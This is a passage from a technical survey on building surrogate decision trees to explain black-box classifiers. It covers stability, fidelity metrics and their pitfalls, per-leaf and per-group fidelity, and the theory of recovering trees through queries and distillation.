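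A harder test used 506 records of house prices in Boston, with a random forest and a support vector machine as the black boxes. The most important features in the forest's tree were the share of residents with low social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the support vector machine's tree, crime replaced pollution. The readable splits accounted for 74.5% of the total error reduction in the forest's tree but only 26.3% in the support vector machine's tree, which was therefore a much less complete explanation.

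Some stable splits also applied to few or no real houses. One branch of the forest's tree suggested that larger houses in poorer areas could cost less than smaller ones in richer areas, but it covered only 1.2% of the records, or about six houses. Two branches of the support vector machine's tree contained no real houses. Uniform sampling can produce any number of synthetic inputs in such regions, so the vote there can be unanimous. Lu and Lee recommend printing the share of real records at each node and removing branches that have none.

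The method needs many queries. Lu and Lee consider samples of 60,000 sufficient when there are fewer than 20 continuous features. If each of the 100 repetitions uses a sample that large, one readable split takes six million queries.

### Stable trees with stable errors

A stable tree can make the same errors on every run. In the original loan example, a single-leaf tree that refuses everybody is perfectly stable and has a fidelity of 85%, but it never shows when the classifier approves a loan. The approximation trees are a less extreme case. On most of the real datasets, they agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of cases, about the same as the unstable baseline. A tree that comes out the same in 86 of 100 runs can therefore still disagree with the forest on about one case in five, and mostly on the same cases each time.

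An investigator should therefore report stability and fidelity separately. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) do this for linear surrogates in *ϕ-Table*, giving one figure for how well the surrogate fits the black box and another for how much its coefficients change when they resample the inputs.

These methods also hold the black box fixed. If a bank retrained its classifier on another year's applicants, the resulting tree might differ, however many synthetic inputs the investigator used. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker leave that source of variation to future work.

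Forcing a choice between splits can also hide useful information. If age and years of work are almost equally good first splits and the procedure always picks age, the reader can't tell that a tree starting with years of work would describe the classifier almost as well. Reporting the second-best split and the gap in gain at each important node would preserve that information, and the approximation-tree test already calculates both.

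## Measuring fidelity

A fidelity figure belongs to one distribution of inputs, *D*, so the symbol for it should name *D*. For a tree *T* and a classifier *f*,

F_D(*T*) = P( *T*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ), with *x* drawn from *D*

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, use the same definition of fidelity for attacks that copy a model by querying it. They call a copy functionally equivalent only if it agrees with the original on every possible input, which small trees rarely do. A functionally equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 on every distribution.

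### Three figures for one tree

The classifier in the earlier example approves applicants who are over 30 and have more than 10 years of work, while the tree tests only years of work. The tree's fidelity was 100% on real applicants, none of whom started work before age 20, and 81.25% on synthetic applicants whose age and years of work were drawn independently.

Suppose the bank opens a branch in a region where people start work at 16 and stay employed without a gap. Applicants there aged 26 to 30 have worked for more than 10 years, so the tree approves them and the classifier refuses them. If ages are spread evenly between 20 and 60, they make up a tenth of applicants and fidelity is 90%. Neither model has changed, and all three fidelity figures are correct.

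Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured such changes on real data. Their black box was a five-layer neural network. They built each explanation on records from one place and tested it on records from another: a different US state for bail decisions, school district for graduation, and county for diabetes. The table compares two kinds of if-then rule set. MUSE fits only the original data, while ROPE looks for rules that still agree with the network under the worst of many small changes to a few features.

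| Data | MUSE: original | MUSE: shifted | ROPE: original | ROPE: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Graduation | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

MUSE has higher fidelity than ROPE on all three original datasets but lower fidelity on all three shifted ones, so even the ranking of two surrogates depends on *D*. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured fidelity on the original datasets using the same records they used to build the explanations, so ordinary overfitting may account for part of the drop in MUSE's fidelity.

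Synthetic data can differ from real data as much as two real populations differ from each other. The copy of the Mexican mortgage system had a fidelity of 96.5% on synthetic applicants and 85% on real ones. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which tests attacks on random forests, reports fidelity on both uniform inputs and test data. The first measures how well a copy fits the decision boundaries over the whole input space, and the second measures how well it matches the model on realistic cases.

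Some synthetic datasets are too unrealistic for measuring fidelity, because the score would mainly reflect agreement on people who cannot exist. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added normally distributed noise to five numerical features in a census dataset. About 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero for both, independent noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

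For an auditor, held-out real records are the best default, but there may be few of them. A fidelity estimate *F* from *n* inputs has a standard error of √(*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*). Craven and Shavlik measured 94.1% fidelity for TREPAN on 303 heart patients, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%. With 100,000 synthetic inputs, the standard error would be under 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate would be of fidelity on the synthetic distribution, which differs from that of the real records.

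### Agreement, F₁ and class imbalance

Fidelity is usually measured as the share of inputs to which the tree and the classifier give the same label, so every disagreement counts equally. This is misleading when one class is rare. If the classifier refuses 95% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf that refuses everyone has 95% fidelity. A tree with 97% fidelity disagrees with the classifier only (97 − 95)/(100 − 95) = 40% less often than the single-leaf tree.

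F₁, the measure Bastani and colleagues use for classification, concentrates on one class. For approvals it is

F₁ = 2 × (applicants both models approve) / (applicants the tree approves + applicants the classifier approves)

The next table applies both measures to 1,000 applicants, of whom the classifier approves 50.

| Tree | Classifier's approvals found | Wrong approvals | Agreement | F₁ for approvals | F₁ for refusals | Gap closed |
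|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0.97 | 0% |
| Strict | 20 of 50 | 0 | 97% | 0.57 | 0.98 | 40% |
| Lenient | 50 of 50 | 30 | 97% | 0.77 | 0.98 | 40% |

The strict and lenient trees agree with the black box equally often but would give a reader very different ideas of who gets a loan. Their F₁ scores for approvals differ, while F₁ for refusals is high even for the single-leaf tree. A report should therefore state which class an F₁ score refers to. The counts used to calculate the score are even more informative.

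### Comparing probabilities

If the classifier returns probabilities, the investigator can measure how far they are from the tree's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives an approval probability of 0.51 and the tree gives 0.49. The labels differ although the probabilities almost match. With 0.99 and 0.55, the labels match but the probabilities are far apart.

*BELLATREX* (2022), a method for explaining individual predictions of random forests, defines fidelity as one minus the distance between the surrogate's output and the forest's. When the output is a single probability, the distance is the absolute difference. Imbalance can also inflate this measure. If all the classifier's approval probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.09, a surrogate that always outputs 0.05 scores at least 0.96.

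*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) measures fidelity as label agreement for classification and as one minus the average relative error for numerical predictions. Relative error is a poor choice for probabilities because the same difference of 0.01 counts as a 50% error between 0.01 and 0.02 but a 2% error between 0.50 and 0.51.

R² compares the surrogate's errors with how much the classifier's outputs vary. RDocumentation's *TreeSurrogate* page, which describes a surrogate-tree tool for the programming language R, gives the formula

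R² = 1 − Var( *T*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) ) / Var( *f*(*x*) )

Here *T* and *f* stand for the predicted probabilities. A constant output now scores zero, however rare approvals are. But the formula ignores any constant error because it uses the variance of the differences. A surrogate whose probabilities are all 0.1 too high has an R² of 1, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it approves everyone the classifier gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Reporting the mean difference as well would reveal the error.

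### Skill against a reference

The "gap closed" column in the table above is a special case of a measure that Burger proposed. He separates fidelity loss, which is the average squared difference between surrogate and classifier, from target-model skill, which compares that loss with the loss of a stated reference *r*:

loss L_D(*T*) = E[ ( *T*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) )² ]

skill = 1 − L_D(*T*) / L_D(*r*)

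A skill of 1 means exact agreement, and 0 means no improvement on the reference. If *T* and *f* are labels coded as 0 and 1, each disagreement adds 1 to the sum, so the loss is one minus the fidelity. If the reference is a single-leaf tree with 95% fidelity, a tree with 97% fidelity has a skill of 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4. A tree with 93% fidelity on the same applicants has a skill of −0.4.

Burger tested local surrogates, each of which describes the classifier only around one chosen input. The black box was a small neural network trained on 2,000 points with two features. He picked 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided. For each input, he drew normally distributed points around it and fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels. He then used separate points to compare each regression with a constant equal to the network's average probability on the fitting points. The results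 were as follows.

| Distance from the chosen input | Share of test points | Loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogate was least faithful near the input it was supposed to explain, and the overall figures don't show this because few test points fell there. Training on the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference.

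These numbers do not apply to whole trees. They come from logistic surrogates on one two-dimensional problem, at inputs chosen for being close to the decision boundary, and a global tree has no chosen input to measure distances from. The definitions still apply, since they only require two models that can label the same inputs. The distinction between the fitting and evaluation distributions also applies. An investigator can train a tree on random inputs, as was done with rules in the NeuroRule experiments, and measure its fidelity on real patients.

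The identity behind the last row of the table also applies to trees, because a tree's leaves divide the inputs into separate regions. For any such division, the overall loss is the average of the regional losses, weighted by each region's share of inputs.

In another experiment, Burger changed how he sampled the inputs, which altered the surrogates' coefficients but hardly changed their loss. Similarly, resampling can change a tree's splits with little effect on its fidelity.

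The investigator chooses the reference for comparison. Comparing the surrogate with a single leaf shows whether it has learned anything beyond the most common class. A tree trained on the original records would be a harder test and would show how much the queries added.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

The lower limit on the telephone-fault tree's accuracy came from a general bound. The classifier is wrong on a share 1 − accuracy(*f*) of inputs, and the tree disagrees with it on a share 1 − fidelity. On all the remaining inputs the tree is right, so

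accuracy(*T*) ≥ accuracy(*f*) + fidelity − 1

For TREPAN on heart disease, the network's accuracy and the tree's fidelity give a lower bound on the tree's accuracy of 84.5% + 94.1% − 100% = 78.6%. The tree's measured accuracy was 81.8%. The bound also holds on the other three datasets. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the same figures can be used to calculate how often the network was right in those cases.

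| Dataset | Lower bound on tree accuracy | Measured tree accuracy | Disagreements in which the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 78.6% | 81.8% | 73% |
| Promoters | 76.3% | 87.6% | 60% |
| Protein coding | 86.5% | 91.4% | 68% |
| Voting | 88.1% | 90.8% | 67% |

On all four datasets, the network was right more often than wrong when it disagreed with the tree. On heart disease, for example, the models disagreed on 5.9% of patients. This was made up of about 4.3% for whom the network was right and 1.6% for whom the tree was right, which accounts for the 2.7-point difference in accuracy.

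The bound only works if all three figures come from the same distribution. Fidelity on synthetic inputs guarantees nothing about accuracy on real ones.

Equal accuracy is also no evidence of high fidelity. In *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Saha, Aggarwal and Hans (2021) report 66.5% accuracy for a nearest-neighbour classifier on German credit data and 66% for its TREPAN surrogate, but fidelity of only 71.5%. The classifier and the tree therefore disagreed on 57 of the 200 test applicants, with the classifier right on 29 of them and the tree on 28.

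### Fidelity at each leaf

Since the leaves divide up the inputs, a tree's overall fidelity is

F_D(*T*) = Σ reach(leaf) × fidelity(leaf)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. Suppose one leaf receives 5% of applicants and matches the classifier on only half of them, while the rest of the tree is right 97.4% of the time. Overall fidelity is still 95%. An applicant in the bad leaf gets a clear list of reasons that is no better than a coin toss at matching the classifier's decision.

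*ReasonX* defines fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's label. The easiest estimate is the share of training examples at the leaf with that label, but this is too optimistic, because the learner chose the splits so that those same examples would share a label. A leaf with five examples, all labelled "refused", would get an estimate of 100%.

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, measured this bias on 25 two-class datasets with neural networks as the black boxes. The estimates were on average 6 percentage points too high, and 19 points too high on a dataset of sonar signals. To correct them, they set aside a third of the training data for calibration and used a method called Venn-Abers:

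1. Label the calibration examples with the black box, and record the probability that the tree gives for each.
2. Add the new input to these examples, pretending that its label is 0. Fit a rising step function that converts the tree's probabilities into observed frequencies, and read off the value for the new input.
3. Repeat step 2, pretending that the label is 1.
4. Report the two values as an interval. When there are few similar calibration examples, the pretended label has more influence and the interval is wider.

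The corrected estimates were wrong by less than one point on average, and the trees' overall fidelity stayed at about 88%. In a drug-discovery example, a network predicted whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme. For molecules that dissolve easily in water, one leaf predicted no blocking with a fidelity between 0.961 and 1. Another leaf had a fidelity interval of 0.451 to 0.656, and Johansson and colleagues labelled it "indecisive" instead of giving it a class.

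An investigator who can generate inputs can more simply draw 1,000 new ones that satisfy the leaf's path, query the classifier, and count how often it agrees with the leaf's label. The standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, but the result depends on how realistic the inputs are within that leaf.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

A tree can also agree with the classifier more often for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extracted small decision trees and other surrogates from classifiers trained on four datasets. The table gives their results for trees that explain neural networks, in percentage points of agreement.

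| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex (2) | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (5) | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex (2) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (2) | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gaps are small on three datasets and large on the fourth, at 11.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.7 over five runs. Noise is unlikely to explain all of that gap, although taking the worst of five groups exaggerates it somewhat when some groups are small. The group with the lowest fidelity isn't always the smallest. On the income data, the figures imply that the sex with lower fidelity made up about two thirds of the people.

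Balancing the groups in the trees' training data did not reliably reduce the gaps. Retraining the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally cut the mean gap in agreement from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the gap in AUROC, which measures how well the surrogate ranks people the black box accepts above those it rejects, rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points. When one class is rare, a surrogate can have high agreement but a low AUROC. In a version of the intensive-care test where the black box predicted death for only about 3% of patients, agreement differed between the sexes by at most 0.6 points, while the trees' AUROC differed by up to 6.6.

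Equal fidelity in every group is still not enough for an auditor who wants to compare approval rates. In each group, the tree's approval rate is the classifier's rate plus the average of *T*(*x*) − *f*(*x*), with approvals coded as 1 and refusals as 0. Subtracting one group from the other gives a result that Balagopalan and colleagues state as a theorem:

gap in the tree's approval rates − gap in the classifier's approval rates = difference between the groups' average errors

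A tree's false positives and false negatives offset each other in a group's rate of positive predictions, so the direction of its errors matters. Suppose a classifier approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The tree agrees with the classifier on 95% of each group, but wrongly refuses the other 5% of group A and wrongly approves the other 5% of group B. It then approves 45% of group A and 35% of group B, so the gap is 10 percentage points instead of the classifier's 20, although the tree's fidelity is the same in both groups.

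*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, lists mismatch between an explanation and its model as one of three causes of unequal explanations. For surrogate trees, the investigator can measure this mismatch directly by comparing the tree's labels with the classifier's within each group.

### Paths that no test input reaches

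Held-out data may not reach every leaf. For TREPAN surrogates of random forests, Saha and colleagues counted how many root-to-leaf paths their test data covered. The last column gives the fidelity they report for random forests on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths reached by test data | Share reached | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 42 | 28 | 67% | 100% |
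| US executions | 161 | 58 | 36% | 100% |
| German credit | 149 | 72 | 48% | 99% |
| Adult income | 4,171 | 1,829 | 44% | 100% |

On three of the four datasets, more than half of the tree's rules had no test inputs. Each of these rules probably applies to few real cases, so its errors would barely change overall fidelity. But the tree shows it like any other rule, and a reader who asks about such a case has no evidence that the rule is right. The rules that did have test inputs often had only a few. The German credit test set has 200 applicants, an average of fewer than three for each rule reached.

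Saha and colleagues generated as many synthetic inputs as there were test records, spread them over the paths, and reached every path. Their generator imitates relationships in the real data, such as the one between education and salary, but drops any that conflict with a path's conditions, so some of the inputs may be unrealistic. If only unrealistic inputs can reach a path, it is better to remove the path than to test it, as with the empty branches in Lu and Lee's trees.

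### What a fidelity report should state

A fidelity report should name the distribution, say how many inputs the figure rests on, and confirm that none of them helped to build the tree. It should also give the measure and the score of a simple reference, followed by results for each leaf and for any group of people the reader cares about. For a loan tree with 12 leaves, all of this fits in a paragraph:

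The tree gives the same label as the classifier for 96% of 2,000 held-out applicants from last year (95% interval, 95.1% to 96.9%). Refusing everyone would match the classifier on 85%, so the tree closes 73% of the gap between that baseline and full agreement. Fidelity is 97% for women and 95% for men. The tree's approval rate is 1 point higher than the classifier's for women and 1 point lower for men. Eleven of the tree's twelve leaves received at least 50 applicants each, and their fidelity ranges from 88% to 99%. The twelfth leaf received none, but its fidelity was 71% on 1,000 synthetic applicants drawn for it.

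## What can be recovered in theory

A surrogate tree may disagree with the classifier because the investigator made too few queries, or because no tree of readable size matches the classifier. If the classifier is itself a small tree, for example because a company has put a simple set of rules behind an online form, the question is how many queries are needed to recover it; otherwise, it is how closely a small tree can match it. Most of the theory assumes *n* yes/no features, which allow 2ⁿ different inputs.

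### Recovering a hidden tree

Suppose the classifier is exactly a tree with at most *d* levels of splits, and therefore at most 2ᵈ leaves. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, give a randomised algorithm that recovers it, with a small chance of failure, in roughly

2²ᵈ + 2ᵈ log₂ *n*

queries. The formula omits constants and, in the first term, a factor that grows polynomially with *d*. With five levels and 100 features, it comes to 1,024 + 213, or about 1,240 queries, out of some 10³⁰ possible inputs. Doubling the number of features adds only 32 queries.

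The number of features matters so little because the algorithm first works with groups of features. It assigns features to groups at random and gives every feature in a group the same value, so each group acts as a single feature. A tree with three levels tests at most seven features. With 512 groups, the chance that any two of the seven share a group is about 4%. Once the algorithm has learned how the label depends on the groups, it looks for the feature that matters in each relevant group. It takes two inputs that differ only in that group and have different labels, changes half of the group's features, and checks the resulting label. Each query halves the number of candidates, so finding one feature among a million takes about 20 queries.

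No algorithm can do much better than the second term. Suppose the investigator already knows the top four levels of a five-level tree, and those levels test four of the 100 features. Each of the 16 splits on the fifth level could still test any of the other 96, which leaves 96¹⁶ possible classifiers. In the worst case, each answer of "approve" or "refuse" rules out at most half of those remaining, so the investigator needs at least 16 × log₂ 96 queries, which rounds up to 106.

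It is possible to know the classifier exactly without having a readable tree. The randomised algorithm builds on a method that writes the classifier as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity depends on whether an odd number of chosen features are "yes". *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2021) shows that about the same number of queries is enough to output a tree with at most *d* levels, but the computing time then grows like 2 to a power proportional to *d*².

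Numerical features require a search for each threshold, which takes far fewer queries than random examples. The original loan classifier, for instance, approves incomes above 70 with debts below 10. An investigator who holds debt at 5 can query an income of 50, then 75, then 62.5, and so on. Ten queries narrow the range that contains the threshold from 100 to 0.1. With *N* random low-debt applicants, the gap between the two incomes on either side of the threshold averages about 200/*N*, so the same precision takes about 2,000 low-debt applicants, or 4,000 applicants in all.

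### Queries compared with random examples

The next table gives bounds from the 2021 paper for algorithms that output a tree within the stated limit on levels or leaves. Here *s* is the number of leaves, and ε is the share of inputs on which the recovered tree may disagree with the classifier. O(*d*) means at most a constant times *d*. The table omits constants and the dependence on the permitted chance of failure.

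| Hidden tree | Input distribution | Random labelled examples | Chosen queries | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* levels, error ε | any | (2ᵈ log *n*)/ε | none | n^O(d) / ε |
| *d* levels, error ε | any | *d* 2ᵈ/ε | 2ᵈ log *n* | 2^O(d²) / ε |
| *d* levels, exact | not needed | none | 2²ᵈ + 2ᵈ log *n* | 2^O(d²) |
| *s* leaves, error ε | uniform | (*s* log *n*)/ε | none | ((s log n)/ε)^O(log n) |
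| *s* leaves, error ε | uniform | (*s* log *s*)/ε | *s* log *n* | (s/ε)^O(log s) |

When approximate agreement is enough, choosing the inputs saves few labels. For five levels, 100 features and a 5% error, the first row gives about 4,250 labels and the second about 3,400. The larger saving is in computing time. In the last two rows, the exponent depends on log *s* instead of log *n*, which greatly reduces the time needed for a small tree with many irrelevant features.

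The saving in labels is clearer for exact recovery. Two different trees with at most *d* levels disagree on at least 1/2ᵈ of uniform inputs, so random examples can recover the tree exactly if ε is below 1/2ᵈ. For five levels and 100 features, this takes about 6,800 labelled random examples, compared with 1,240 queries. It also follows that if the classifier and the surrogate both have at most five levels and fidelity on uniform inputs is above 96.9%, the two must be identical.

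*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) gives a stronger contrast between random examples and queries, for uniform inputs and trees whose number of leaves grows polynomially with *n*. A learner that uses only averages over random examples needs a number of steps that is at least *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*. With queries, the exponent falls to log log *n* if the output must be a tree, and to a constant if it can take another form.

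CART uses only averages, because it compares class shares. Suppose the label depends on whether an odd number of ten particular features, out of 100, are "yes". Every possible first split leaves both classes equally common on each side, which gives CART no way to distinguish the ten features from the rest, and there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. An investigator with queries can pick one input, change its features one at a time, and see which changes flip the label. This identifies the ten features in 101 queries. TREPAN's extra inputs would not help, because it also compares class shares among random inputs, rather than comparing inputs that differ in a single feature.

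For uniform inputs, the fastest known algorithm that outputs a tree takes time polynomial in *n* multiplied by

(s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε))

according to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026). It also works if the classifier is not a small tree, in which case it finds one nearly as good as the best tree with *s* leaves. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2022), in *Reconstructing Decision Trees*, describe fully polynomial time as a central open problem. For arbitrary distributions, *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard, even with queries. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve a great many other problems for which nobody has found one.

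Some algorithms avoid this difficulty by using a more powerful type of query. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes how to learn trees with polynomially many leaves exactly and in polynomial time, using ordinary queries and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete classifier and receives either confirmation or an input on which it is wrong. A black box cannot answer such a query, but random testing can approximate the answer. If two models agree on 300 inputs drawn at random from a distribution, there is 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 1% of that distribution.

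### Eliminating candidate trees

Huang and Jin (2025), in *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, choose queries by keeping track of every tree that fits the answers so far. A full tree with *d* levels has 2ᵈ − 1 splits, each of which can test any of *n* features, and 2ᵈ leaves, each with one of two labels. The number of candidates is therefore

n^(2ᵈ − 1) × 2^(2ᵈ)

Two levels and three features give 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 trees. Huang and Jin do not list the candidates. They write one logical formula whose solutions are the candidate trees, and then repeat four steps:

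1. For each input not yet queried, estimate how many remaining trees give each label, using a program that approximately counts a formula's solutions.
2. Query the input for which the smaller of the two counts is largest.
3. Add the answer to the formula, which removes every tree that gives the other label.
4. Stop if one tree remains, or if a logic solver proves that all the remaining trees give the same label on every input.

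In the example with 432 trees, the method queried seven of the eight possible inputs, and the estimated count fell to 216, 108, 72, 35, 17, 9 and then 1. With five features and four levels, there were 2 × 10¹⁵ candidate trees, and the method queried 26 of the 32 possible inputs. About 41 million trees remained just before the end, all giving the same labels. Choosing a single query took up to about 4,000 seconds, so querying all 32 inputs would have been far easier. The method saved the most queries with five features and two levels, where nine were enough.

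If every query halved the number of candidates, the investigator would need about as many queries as the base-2 logarithm of that number. But halving is not always possible. Suppose the classifier either refuses everyone or approves only one unknown combination of answers to *d* yes-or-no questions. Each refusal rules out only one of the 2ᵈ combinations, so the investigator may have to try them all. Huang and Jin give no worst-case bound on the number of queries, and they assume that the black box never gives a wrong answer.

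The method's main attraction is that it ends with a proof that no other classifier of the assumed form fits the answers. The formula could also reveal that the assumption is false, because if it has no solutions left, no tree with *d* levels matches the classifier.

### Classifiers that no small tree matches

Parity of ten yes/no features is a simple function, but no small tree can represent it. Changing any one feature changes the label, so an exact tree must test all ten on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. If inputs are uniformly distributed, a leaf whose path omits any feature is wrong on half of the inputs that reach it. A tree with 64 leaves therefore has a fidelity of at most 50% + 64/2,048, or 53.1%, which is little better than guessing.

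A general bound used by Blanc and colleagues gives the same leaf count. Over uniformly random inputs, a tree with *s* leaves has an average of at most log₂ *s* features whose change would flip the label. For ten-feature parity the average is ten, so *s* is at least 1,024. An investigator can estimate this average for any black box with yes/no features by changing one random feature in each of many such inputs. If there are 100 features and 12% of the changes flip the label, the average is 12, and an exact tree needs at least 4,096 leaves.

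The tree format is the obstacle here. Vidal and Ferry point out that decision diagrams, in which separate branches can rejoin, can represent such patterns compactly. A diagram for ten-feature parity only has to track whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even, so it needs one question node at the top and two on each of the other nine levels, or 19 in all.

A tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary. For the earlier classifier that approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt, a staircase of *k* bands has an error of 1/(4*k*), which is 5% for five bands and 1% for 25. In each band, the tree mislabels the two small triangles between the diagonal and the threshold. A classifier that compares *x*₃ with the average of *x*₁ and *x*₂, all uniform between 0 and 1, needs a larger tree. With a *k* × *k* grid on *x*₁ and *x*₂ and one threshold for *x*₃ in each cell, the error is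 1/(6*k*). Getting below 1% takes a 17 × 17 grid and 578 leaves, compared with about 50 leaves for the two-feature diagonal.

More regenerated data would not remove these errors. Bastani and colleagues' theorem shows only that the surrogate converges to the ideal greedy tree, and the copying framework guarantees zero error only if the surrogate's model family includes the classifier.

Theorists have also studied tests that check whether a classifier is close to a small tree without growing one. The test by Blanc and colleagues distinguishes classifiers close to a tree with *s* leaves from those far from every tree with s^O((log s)²/ε³) leaves, using fewer queries than learning would take. But with *s* = 32 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 25,000 before constants, so the test is of no practical use at that size. The test by Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon works for any input distribution and has a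 narrower gap between its two size limits. It distinguishes trees with *d* levels from classifiers far from every tree with *d*² levels, so for *d* = 5 the upper limit is 25 levels. A classifier between the two limits may pass or fail.

### Distillation with full access to the model

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies what changes when the investigator has the whole model, not just its answers. Distillation replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves similarly. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") distillation, the algorithm receives a source model *f*, including its weights if it is a neural network, and unlabelled inputs from an unknown distribution *D*. It must output a model *g* from a chosen target class, such as trees with at most 15 splits.

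A source class is (ε, δ)-distillable into a target class if some algorithm achieves

P( error of *g* ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, where the error is P( *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) )

for every source model and every *D*. In other words, the fidelity on *D* is at least 1 − ε, except with probability δ. Labels are free because the algorithm has the model. It needs samples only to learn which inputs are common in the population.

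Perfect distillation is possible if an algorithm can meet this condition for every ε and δ above zero. Boix-Adserà proves that O(log(1/δ)/ε) samples are then enough, however complicated the two classes are. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 300 samples (ln(20)/0.01).

An example shows why so few samples are enough. Suppose the source model refuses everyone, and the target class contains only rules of the form "approve if income is above *i*", where *i* is a whole number. No such rule refuses every possible income, but one with a high enough *i* refuses nearly everyone in any real population. The investigator can draw 300 incomes and set *i* to the highest. The resulting rule approves more than 1% of the population only if all 300 draws missed the top 1% of earners, and the chance of that is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

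For surrogate trees, the condition is very restrictive. If the number of possible inputs is finite, perfect distillation requires the target class to contain an exact copy of every source model. The algorithm can then output that copy without seeing any samples. The theorem also fixes the target class in advance, so it does not cover cases where an investigator allows larger trees to get higher fidelity. It limits only the number of samples, so finding the copy may still take an impractical amount of computation.

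Agnostic distillation is closer to the usual situation. The algorithm only has to come within ε of the best model in the target class, but this can take far more samples. Suppose a classifier approves two separate groups of applicants, and a small tree can describe only one of them. An investigator who knows the classifier completely still needs samples to find out which group is larger.

Boix-Adserà's proof combines *m* such choices, each between two inputs that are almost equally common. Telling which is more common takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of that pair, so the total is at least *m*/(20,000ε²). With a million pairs and ε = 1%, that is 500,000 samples. The requirement is less severe for small trees. For full trees with five levels and 100 yes/no features, a standard bound shows that about 135,000 real inputs are enough to come within five percentage points of the best tree,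 with 95% confidence, although finding the tree remains a separate problem.

### Reading a tree from a network's internal units

Access to a network's internals can also reduce computing time. Boix-Adserà gives a polynomial-time algorithm for extracting a tree from a network that computes one implicitly. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which here means that for each path from the root, some weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 when all the conditions along the path hold and 0 otherwise. The weights must also not be too large.

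The algorithm begins with single conditions, such as "feature 7 is yes". For each one, it fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations whose weights are trained to predict whether the condition holds. It keeps the conditions that the probes predict well, extends each with one more condition, and tests the longer combinations the same way. Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of combinations can pass with small weights, so the list stays manageable. The algorithm then estimates how the network labels the inputs that satisfy each remaining combination, and assembles the best tree from these combinations.

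With uniform inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree, and the size of the weights and activations. For other distributions, the time also grows with 2 to the power of the tree's depth.

To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 yes/no features and trained networks to imitate them, using 100,000 examples for trees with up to four levels and a million for trees with five. The practical version kept a fixed number of combinations at each level. The table gives averages over five trees.

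| Levels | Combinations kept per level | Agreement with the true tree | Probes | Share of all possible probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 97.4% | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 81.0% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 93,519 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 74.0% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.4% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The hypothesis evidently held well enough in these networks for the search to work. But every network had learned a small tree from uniform inputs, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained on loans or medical records. The bounds for hidden trees suggest that a moderate number of queries could recover trees this small without using the activations. The advantage of using the activations should appear with larger trees, which the experiment did not include.

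### Converting a forest exactly

A random forest's internals are easier to use because the forest splits on a finite list of thresholds. If it uses 20 income thresholds and 15 debt thresholds, they divide the applicants into 21 × 16 = 336 rectangular cells. The forest gives the same label everywhere in a cell, so one query per cell is enough to learn all the forest's labels. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer published a method that uses these cells to find the smallest single tree that gives the same label as the forest on every input, and therefore has 100% fidelity on any distribution.

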